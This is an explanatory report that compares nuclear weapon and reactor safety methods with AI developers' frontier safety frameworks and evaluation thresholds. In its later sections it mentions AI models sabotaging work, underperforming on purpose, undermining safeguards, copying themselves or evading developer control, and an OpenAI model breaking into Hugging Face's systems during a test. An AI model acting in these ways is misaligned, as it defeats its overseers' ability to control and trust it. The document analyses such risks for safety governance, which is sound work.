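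Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then simulated the effects of nuclear war on the climate in *Nuclear winter* (1983), using models first developed to study volcanic eruptions. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and absorb sunlight, leaving the ground dark and cold. In many of their simulated wars, with explosions equal to several billion tons of TNT, average light fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures could drop to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that a much smaller war, with explosions equal to about 100 million tons of TNT over major cities, could keep land below freezing for months.

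The scientists announced these results with the open aim of promoting arms control, and most of their early critics opposed nuclear disarmament. The critics were partly right about the science, because the models were very simple and the data on smoke were poor. By 1986 Stephen Schneider and a co-author were predicting a ruinous "nuclear fall" instead of an apocalyptic winter. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues replied that the many corrections to their theory had largely cancelled out. More recent models again predict years of frozen summers after a full-scale war, with perhaps half of humanity dying.

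The disagreement continues. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American warheads generally don't. Ross attributes this partly to the laboratories' interest in an aggressive nuclear policy. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise, and the researchers who first predicted a nuclear winter had political aims too.

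The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, offers four scenarios for future research, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It traces the effects from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and finds that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The least understood parts include how cities would burn and how people would behave. The committee ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout.

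The National Academies committee concluded that researchers cannot yet precisely quantify the environmental or economic effects of any given nuclear war. It also noted that plausible wars today would involve far fewer warheads than the early studies assumed. According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much soot there.

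The effects of a nuclear war are therefore less certain than people often assume. Famine might kill more people than the explosions, and until the 1980s experts mostly ignored the smoke-driven cooling that could cause it. This should worry anyone trying to foresee the harms of a newer technology. But the uncertainty is about how terrible a nuclear war would be, and governments don't have to resolve it to know what they need to prevent.

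### Many routes, one launch

The best reply to the view that nuclear risk has no single scenario is that all the scenarios pass through the same step. A bear, a reflection and a border war have nothing in common as initiating events, but none of them can cause a nuclear war unless somebody launches and detonates a warhead. (In October 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm in Minnesota, which led to a mistaken launch alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft nearly took off.) A safeguard against launch or detonation can therefore work against all these scenarios at once. For example, locks that open only with a code and rules that require two people to act together make a warhead harder to use without permission.

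*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree, a diagram of the sequences of events that could cause a failure. As Baum and colleagues summarise it, the tree starts with four kinds of false alarm, caused either by ordinary glitches or by a terrorist's nuclear explosion, in either a crisis or calm times. All four must pass through the same three conferences in the American chain of command before anyone launches a missile. An alarm triggers the first conference automatically, the second assesses the threat, and the third includes the president.

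This arrangement worked in November 1979, when a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a working computer. Bomber crews prepared to take off. The threat assessment conference found that radar and satellites showed no attack, and it ended after six minutes. Its members could make this check without having foreseen that someone might load the wrong tape.

A small example shows how much a shared node can matter. **All the probabilities in it are invented** to keep the arithmetic simple.

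| Route | Chance per year that it begins | Chance that it then leads to an attempt to use a warhead | Chance per year of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Escalation from a local war | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| False alarm | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Crew acting without orders | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Terrorists with a stolen warhead | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02% |
| **Total** | | | **0.12%** |

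If every attempt succeeds, the risk of a nuclear explosion is about 0.12 percent a year. Eliminating false alarms would only lower it to 0.10 percent. If locks and two-person rules stop nine out of ten unauthorized attempts, the combined risk from rogue crews and terrorists falls from 0.07 to 0.007 percent, and the total falls by more than half, to 0.057 percent. The engineers who fit the locks don't need to know why a crew might rebel or how thieves might get into the base.

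Locks don't help with the first three routes, because the launch order is valid and the crew has the codes. Those routes share an earlier node, the leader's decision. If better evidence and more time to think halved the risk from escalation and false alarms, the total would fall to 0.037 percent a year. The risk of a surprise attack would stay the same, since a leader who has planned one already has the time and the evidence. If these yearly risks stayed constant for a century, the two sets of safeguards together would reduce the total risk over that century from about 11 percent to under 4 percent.

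Real routes are less independent than these. Baum and colleagues note that international tension makes wars more likely to start and false alarms more likely to seem real, so all the figures could rise together. A component that several systems rely on can also fail. In November 1961, a single faulty telephone switch in Colorado cut off the US Strategic Air Command from its radar in Greenland and the headquarters for air defence at the same moment. Its officers feared an attack and ordered bombers to prepare for takeoff. Some routes also bypass the safeguards, because a bomb that terrorists built themselves would not have a government's locks on it.

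Human judgment may also be becoming a weaker safeguard against nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response, but warns that new missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten.

### Whether AI has a shared node

The two most plausible candidates are the computing hardware that developers use to train models and access to the finished models' weights.

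Controls on hardware cover a wider range of risks. A government that controlled the chips used in training could delay a model that might otherwise help terrorists make a pathogen, break into computer networks or escape its developers' control. But this is more like controlling enriched uranium than locking a warhead, because the government would be acting before anyone knew what the model could do. It would have to block many harmless models to be sure of stopping a dangerous one. It would also have little control over existing models, which need much less hardware to run than to train.

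Restricting access to a model's weights is closer to a warhead lock, because it covers several routes to harm that begin very differently. While a developer keeps the weights on its own computers, every request from an outside user has to go through its systems, so it can refuse some requests, look for signs of misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Keeping the weights secure also protects against foreign spies and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

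This safeguard is fragile, though. Someone who steals a model's weights, unlike someone who steals a warhead, can make any number of copies, and locking up the original does nothing to stop their use. If a developer publishes the weights, this node disappears for that model. Even when the weights are secure, the developer has a harder job than the owner of a warhead, who hopes never to use it and loses little by keeping it locked. An AI company wants people to use its model constantly, so it has to allow almost every request and still catch the rare dangerous one.

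Like a warhead lock, weight security does nothing about people with valid access. A government can use its own model to crush its opponents, and a company can replace its staff with AI, without stealing any weights.

Valid orders to use nuclear weapons at least come from a few leaders. AI Frontiers expects those leaders to keep the decision for themselves, and notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. The decisions that could gradually disempower people through AI are spread across a vast number of managers, officials and customers, few of whom would have reason to think their decisions were important.

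Whether AI has a useful shared node therefore depends on which outcome people fear. If the worst case is a takeover by superintelligence, hardware is a promising place to intervene, since somebody has to train the system first. It is much less promising against a lasting dictatorship, because whoever controls the hardware might be the dictator.

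## What nuclear engineers could test, and why

Locks and two-person rules make a nuclear warhead harder to misuse, but they do little to protect a warhead in a burning aircraft, where nobody is trying to use it, so engineers had to deal with accidents separately. They could not test a nuclear war, so they worked on smaller outcomes they could define exactly, such as a nuclear explosion after a plane crash or a release of radioactive material from a power plant. Their record is good evidence on whether safety testing needs an agreed worst case, because it includes what engineers could do once they had defined an outcome and what they missed while they concentrated on it.

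### One-point safety

In most nuclear weapons, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a plutonium core called the pit. When detonators set off the shell in the right places at nearly the same moment, the blast squeezes the pit and starts a chain reaction. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the shell at a single point. The lopsided blast may scatter plutonium over the surrounding area, but if the weapon is "one-point safe", there will be practically no nuclear explosion.

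In early American bombs, the nuclear material was in a removable capsule, which the crew inserted on the way to the target. Without the capsule, a bomb that blew up in a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. But nobody could insert a capsule into a missile in flight, and in the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material, called the pit, inside the explosive. This created the risk that an accident could set off a nuclear explosion.

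The computers of the time could not reliably predict what a sealed weapon would do in an accident, so the laboratories ran tests. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that more than a third of the 29 tests Los Alamos ran on its new designs from 1955 to 1957 were safety tests. Another series in autumn 1958 was almost entirely about one-point safety. Some designs passed, and the military deployed them. On 31 October 1958 the United States suspended nuclear testing.

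The designers used the pause to go back over some puzzling results. In June 1959 two of them, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that the outcome seemed to depend critically on where in the shell the detonation began. A weapon that had passed its test with the detonation starting at one point might fail if it started at another. This finding cast doubt on four weapon systems already in service.

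Los Alamos could not settle the matter with full nuclear tests, so its staff ran a series of small experiments. They built a weapon with too little plutonium or uranium for a chain reaction, detonated the explosive at one point and took measurements. Then they repeated the experiment with slightly more material each time, until a reaction just began to multiply. The results allowed them to work out how the complete weapon would behave. They ran 35 such experiments in 1960 and 1961, and the most energetic released nuclear energy equal to that of 0.4 pounds of explosive.

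The experiments led the laboratory to refit one weapon with a safer design, which by luck had already been through a full nuclear test. In January 1966, a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. The high explosive in at least one bomb went off when it hit the ground, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt wrote that without the refit, a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely.

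One-point safety is only part of warhead safety. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, pointed out that the rule does not cover an accident that sets off the explosive at several points. If those points were close to the detonators and went off almost together, a large nuclear explosion would be certain. A mechanical device can prevent this, but a warhead has to meet the rule without one. So a warhead that meets the rule could be more dangerous than one that fails it but has the device.

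### The limits of 1968

In the 1950s American officials tried to decide how much risk of an accidental nuclear explosion the public would accept. One study assumed that people would tolerate such explosions about as often as major natural disasters. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that the study recommended a maximum chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s several methods of calculation were in use, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all weapons, or to a year or a weapon's lifetime. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident.

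Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, settled these questions in two messages to the Atomic Energy Commission in March and April 1968. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, reprints the wording.

| Situation | What must not happen | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| The high explosive detonates at any one point. | A nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT | One in a million |
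| The warhead is in normal storage or use and has not received the signal that precedes arming. | A nuclear detonation | One in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| The warhead is in an accident, such as a crash or fire, and has not received that signal. | A nuclear detonation | One in a million per accident |

The four-pound threshold is part of the one-point rule, while Walske's other two limits refer to a nuclear detonation without a yield threshold. Engineers soon used the four-pound threshold more widely. *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, gives it as the normal meaning of a significant nuclear yield.

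Walske's most useful decision was probably to set the third limit per accident. How often bombers crash depends on pilots, weather and orders, which a warhead designer can't control or predict. With a limit per accident, the designer only had to work out what the warhead would do once the plane had crashed. The total risk depends on how many accidents there are. If all 32 recorded American nuclear weapon accidents had involved warheads that just met the limit, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000.

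These limits are somewhat arbitrary. Nobody derived them from a theory of acceptable risk, and Drell's panel saw "nothing magic" in one in a million or in four pounds. The panel also found no clear answer to how safe is safe enough. An engineer can still work towards such a limit, as long as everyone understands it in the same way.

### Three million crashes

The obvious way to check a limit is to test the warhead many times and count the failures. Suppose that engineers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

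(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate when *n* is large. Outside engineering, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications from an operation.

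| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | About 9 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the trials can't show that. A warhead with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in an accident, a thousand times Walske's limit, would still pass 300 trials in a row about 74 percent of the time.

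The first row is the number of American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if every accident had been a fair trial of the same complete weapon, together they would show only that the chance of an explosion was below about 9 percent per accident. They are much weaker evidence than that because some of the bombs had no capsule. Weaver reports that safety engineers at Sandia also concluded, around 1968, that the number of weapons in accidents was far too small for a meaningful calculation.

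Wolfgang (2012) explains in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that it is almost impossible to verify a failure rate of one in a million through deliberate tests, because engineers would have to test far more parts than the weapons programme would ever make.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. An engineer would learn very little about a fire from three million drops onto concrete. If Los Alamos had repeated its 1958 tests a thousand times, always starting the detonation at the same point, the staff would have become more confident about that point but learned nothing about the others.

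### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's engineers needed a way to meet the one-in-a-million safety standard without running three million tests. They also had a warning from the 1961 accident over North Carolina. The bomber's breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one of its two hydrogen bombs, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later noted that short circuits or human error had put the same kind of switch in the armed position on other flights.

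The engineers began by burning and breaking components to see what would happen. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers kept the remains in a "burned board room", which they showed to managers and visiting officials.

The engineers concluded that they could never list every accident, so they designed the warhead so that most accidents would affect it in a few predictable ways. Their system, which dates from 1972, encloses the parts that fire the explosive in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Arming signals can enter only through switches called strong links.

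A warhead has two switches called strong links. One closes only when it receives a complicated pattern of signals from the operator, which is very unlikely to occur by chance, and it locks if it receives the wrong pattern. The other closes only when it senses motion that fits the weapon's flight, such as a particular trajectory or spin. If a live power line touches a crashed warhead, the current therefore has to get past both switches to set it off.

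A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any switch, so each warhead also has a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature than the strong links. By the time the fire is hot enough to ruin the strong links, the warhead can no longer work. Wolfgang compares this to a race between an ice cream bar and a steel padlock to see which melts first.

The House panel gave each strong link a failure probability of about one in a thousand in an accident. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

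1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which is Walske's limit. The rule of three now asks for about 3,000 successful trials of each link rather than three million of the whole warhead, and 3,000 trials are at least conceivable.

The calculation depends heavily on the two links failing independently. Suppose one accident in 10,000 is violent enough to defeat both links at once. The chance that both fail is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, and engineers who tested each link separately would probably never find out. This is why the two links work on different principles and why the weak link matters. Weaver warns that true independence becomes harder to achieve as a system gets more complex.

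The engineers' physics models could also be wrong, so a stated risk of one in a million is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. Until the late 1980s, computers could model a nuclear detonation in only two dimensions. The House Armed Services Committee panel reported that three-dimensional calculations, when they became possible, showed that the older models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that some warheads in the stockpile carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than anyone had believed.

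The fix was also slow to reach the weapons. The first bomb with the new system entered service in 1977, and by 1990 only about half the stockpile had it. The armed forces worried that each extra switch could fail and stop a weapon from working in a war. Drell's panel wanted independent teams to look for dangers the designers had missed. It argued that in any dispute, a weapon should have to be proven safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger should not be enough.

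### From one worst accident to many

Reactor engineers started with distance. In the late 1940s an advisory committee under Edward Teller proposed that nobody should live within a certain radius of a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, applies this rule to a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, and gets a radius of five miles. The rule soon proved unworkable because the circles around Hanford's reactors extended beyond the borders of even that huge site.

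Regulators then asked designers to plan for a "maximum credible accident", the worst that engineers thought could realistically happen. Designers could ignore a meteor strike, for example, because it was possible but not credible. The name later changed to "design-basis accident", and each plant had to cope with several. Each of these accidents begins with a specified failure, such as a major break in the cooling system, a loss of outside power or the ejection of a control rod from the reactor, and the designer has to show that the plant's safety systems can handle it.

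This gave engineers definite problems to solve, but it left open how likely a disaster was. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, while conceding that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

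Later estimates of the chance of a major accident differed widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts from the mid-1960s. In one, analysts had very little operating data and could only show that major accidents were no more frequent than one every 500 years of operation. In the other, analysts estimated one every 100 million to 10 quadrillion years. General Electric (GE) put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, called this "nonsense", and experts in three countries put that chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

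Until 1966, regulators could say that the containment building would hold whatever happened inside the reactor. That year, experts realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through the building. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that they could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable. The commission's staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years, and no more than one in ten million for any single type of accident. By the rule of three, confirming the second figure would take 30 million reactor-years without an accident of that type.

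In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed that regulators consider a whole range of accidents instead of choosing a few standard ones, and draw a curve that set a maximum probability for each size of release. He made the curve stricter for large releases because he believed people dislike one big accident more than many small ones.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the overall risk from nuclear power plants. With nearly 60 experts, he produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full probabilistic risk assessment of these plants. In such an assessment, analysts list initiating events and draw an event tree for each one, which branches wherever a safety system can work or fail. They estimate the probability at each branch with a fault tree that goes down to individual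 pumps, valves and power supplies. Then they multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results for paths that end in the same harm.

The event tree below follows a leak from a small pipe. **The probabilities are invented.** The leak happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails in one in 10 core meltdowns.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Calculation | Frequency |
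|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Little damage | 1/1,000 × 99/100 | About once in 1,010 reactor-years |
| Fails | Holds | Meltdown, small release | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | About once in 111,000 reactor-years |
| Fails | Fails | Meltdown, large release | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | Once in a million reactor-years |

If a large pipe breaks only once in 10,000 reactor-years and the other probabilities are the same, a large break leads to a large release only once in ten million reactor-years. The small leak therefore contributes ten times as much risk, even though the large break is more frightening. If emergency cooling fails more often after a large break, the gap narrows, and the analyst can calculate by how much. A designer who plans only for the worst break cannot make this comparison.

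The method has the same weakness as the strong-link calculation, because one cause can defeat several safeguards. In West Germany a single defect disabled the relays that were supposed to shut down a reactor. Analysts can also add up only the failure paths they have thought of. GE's first attempt at a probabilistic estimate, in the 1950s, failed partly because its staff could not imagine all the ways a reactor might fail.

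Critics attacked the *Reactor Safety Study* for its calculations, its incomplete data and its comparisons of nuclear power with other risks. In early 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disavowed the study's executive summary, an episode the commission now describes as a public humiliation.

### Too large an accident, and too small a wave

About two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

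President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission found that regulators and the industry had been preoccupied with breaks in the largest pipes and had assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive anything smaller. But a large break happens so fast that automatic systems have to deal with it, while a small leak develops slowly and leaves much of the response to people. The operators at Three Mile Island faced a less violent but more confusing accident than the ones engineers had studied.

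Some people had anticipated this. In the 1960s GE had argued that the official design-basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. The *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and Wellock credits the accident with rescuing the study's reputation. But a GE executive had also mocked the regulators' "almost mystical belief" in containment, which was the safeguard that worked.

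The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011 exposed a different weakness. The plant's designers had considered tsunamis, and by 2011 its design basis was a wave of about 5.7 metres, but the wave that arrived was roughly 14 metres high. An earthquake had already cut off outside power, and the water flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. Having several generators is a good safeguard if they fail for separate reasons, but one wave could reach nearly all of them. Starting them successfully in dry rooms, however many times, gave no evidence of how they would perform in a flood.

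At both plants, engineers were right about the outcome to prevent, a melted core and a release of radioactive material, but wrong about how it would happen. Engineers should probably still define a worst case, since even a probabilistic assessment needs one at the end of its branches. However, they should be much more reluctant to settle on one standard route to it.

### What the methods required

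These methods depended on four conditions, and nuclear engineers did not always have all of them.

Nuclear engineers needed a defined end state to tell a pass from a failure. For warheads, this was a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. Everyone also wanted to avoid scattering plutonium, but in 1990 the United States still had no numerical standard for it, so engineers could make warheads safer in this respect but could not show that any was safe enough. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that no public body has yet done so for AI.

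Nuclear engineers also relied on known physics, which let them learn more from each test than the rule of three allows. The Los Alamos staff understood how a chain reaction grows, so they could infer the behaviour of a complete weapon from experiments with much less plutonium. An engineer who knows the temperatures at which two materials fail doesn't need thousands of fires to find out which fails first. Without such knowledge, 300 tests with no failures are evidence only that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

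The third condition was a bounded operating environment. Walske's limits refer to a document describing the conditions a warhead may meet between the stockpile and its target, including accidents. The document never covered every condition. In 1964 a bomber slid on an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. But the designers didn't need to foresee every accident, because an accident can affect a warhead only through a few physical causes, such as heat, impact and electricity. Wolfgang argues that barriers against those causes may also protect against accidents nobody has thought of. This approach still depends on setting the bounds correctly, which Fukushima's designers failed to do.

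Finally, the hazard could not react to the test. A fire doesn't look for the weaker of two switches, the way a person would. Walske's numerical limits on premature detonation cover only faulty components in a warhead that has not received its arming signal. For deliberate misuse, the Pentagon's rules required "positive measures" of prevention but set no probability. If 3,000 identical shocks fail to close a switch, an engineer can be fairly confident about the next one, but 3,000 failed attempts to open a lock are weaker evidence because the next thief may have learned from them.

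## How AI is tested against a list of hazards

Nuclear engineers could test warheads and reactors because somebody had first defined an outcome to prevent. AI developers test for several dangers separately because they have no single outcome to prevent. The leading companies each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers the company tests for, sets a threshold for each, and describes what it will do when a model crosses one. The European Union and California have since drawn up their own lists.

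### Three companies, three lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose ninth version took effect in July, has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers new ones. A third covers misaligned AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has four risk domains.

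| Company | Dangers with a threshold | What the company does when a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | It applies safeguards and publishes its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is justified. |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | At the "High" level it needs safeguards before release. At "Critical" it also needs them during development. |
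| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | It applies safeguards and, for the more severe levels, writes a safety case before release. |

All three companies test for help with biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring on every other danger sooner. They differ on other hazards. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills but has no threshold for them in this policy. Google added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to other measures, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning.

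Google gives the clearest account of where thresholds come from. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. A model that lacks those capabilities counts as an acceptable risk. This is a sensible way to make a vague fear testable, but it sets no threshold for ways of causing harm that nobody has identified.

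OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new because of AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A severe danger can therefore be left off the list because nobody can measure it, or because it develops slowly and people could in principle reverse it. OpenAI keeps a separate set of "Research Categories" for capabilities that don't yet qualify, including a model's ability to underperform on purpose and to undermine safeguards. People who fear loss of control would probably rank those two near the top.

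Even the listed dangers can be hard to define. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, and because yearly gains multiply, this more than doubles the gain. If developers normally use three times as much computing each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double speed, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

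### What happened to the promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in its rewrite of 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

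Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while the others continued, it says, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

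The argument is reasonable up to a point, but any company in a race could use it, and the company making it profits from continuing. Anthropic has retained two conditional promises to delay. One applies if it has a clear lead over its competitors, the other if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research, and in September 2026 Anthropic judged its newest model to be well short of human researchers. By its own assessment, neither promise could yet have required it to delay. The policy also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

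The other two companies also take competitors into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it might release a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google considers whether other public models are as capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little risk.

That reasoning can loosen standards over time even if everyone applies it honestly. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each considers its release acceptable because it raises the total risk by only 10 percent. After the tenth release, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start.

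A threshold can still slow a company down. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Another OpenAI model had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began to monitor all of Astra's work with tools. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covered. In September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, which its *Path to Astra* defines as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

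OpenAI did all this without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is weak evidence that a company can slow down alone, because two weeks is a short time and OpenAI chose the terms itself. OpenAI also concluded that it needed a broader approach than its framework offered, and promised to revise the framework.

### Europe's list and California's

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. It names four "systemic risks" that every developer of a very capable model must assess if it signs the safety chapter:

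- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The European list is open-ended, because signatories must look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The four named risks are the only ones a company can't treat as outside its remit.

The law has already changed what companies test for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, sets risk tiers for exactly these four dangers, including manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own list. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for Europe and California, which includes a threshold for manipulation that its main policy lacks.

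The lists of hazards that companies and governments use resemble one another. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules and for laws in California and New York, so some of the agreement is copying. That makes it weaker evidence that companies and governments are converging on what to fear than independent agreement would be.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level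 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

This wording leaves out most accumulative harm. If AI systems commit a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each, the victims lose $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the limit. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, which would include some slow harms. It could hardly do the same for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because there is no identifiable incident and the loss is neither an injury nor damage to property. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a government that used AI lawfully to entrench itself.

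Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" more broadly, to include existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, the company explains that it deals with California's definition elsewhere. The broader definition could cover an accumulative catastrophe, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is designed to detect one.

The lists also differ widely in how much harm they cover, so two documents about "catastrophe" can be about very different events. California's threshold is 50 people. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. The Office of Technology Assessment's lowest estimate for a nuclear attack on one city was 220,000 deaths, more than 4,000 times California's figure.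 A low threshold is reasonable in a transparency law because it makes companies report on more dangers.

### One evaluation, step by step

A capability evaluation connects one of these dangers to a decision about one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, contains an example from biology. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, published with the model. This one covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly.

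The evaluation starts from two threat models. In the first, which Anthropic calls CB-1, someone with basic technical training uses the model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In CB-2, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities uses it to develop a new one. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for such a team is a shortage of specialists, because perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the necessary expertise. For CB-2, it therefore assesses whether the model could replace one of those specialists, from the design of the weapon to its use. It compares what the team could do with the model to what it could have done using only the best AI of 2023.

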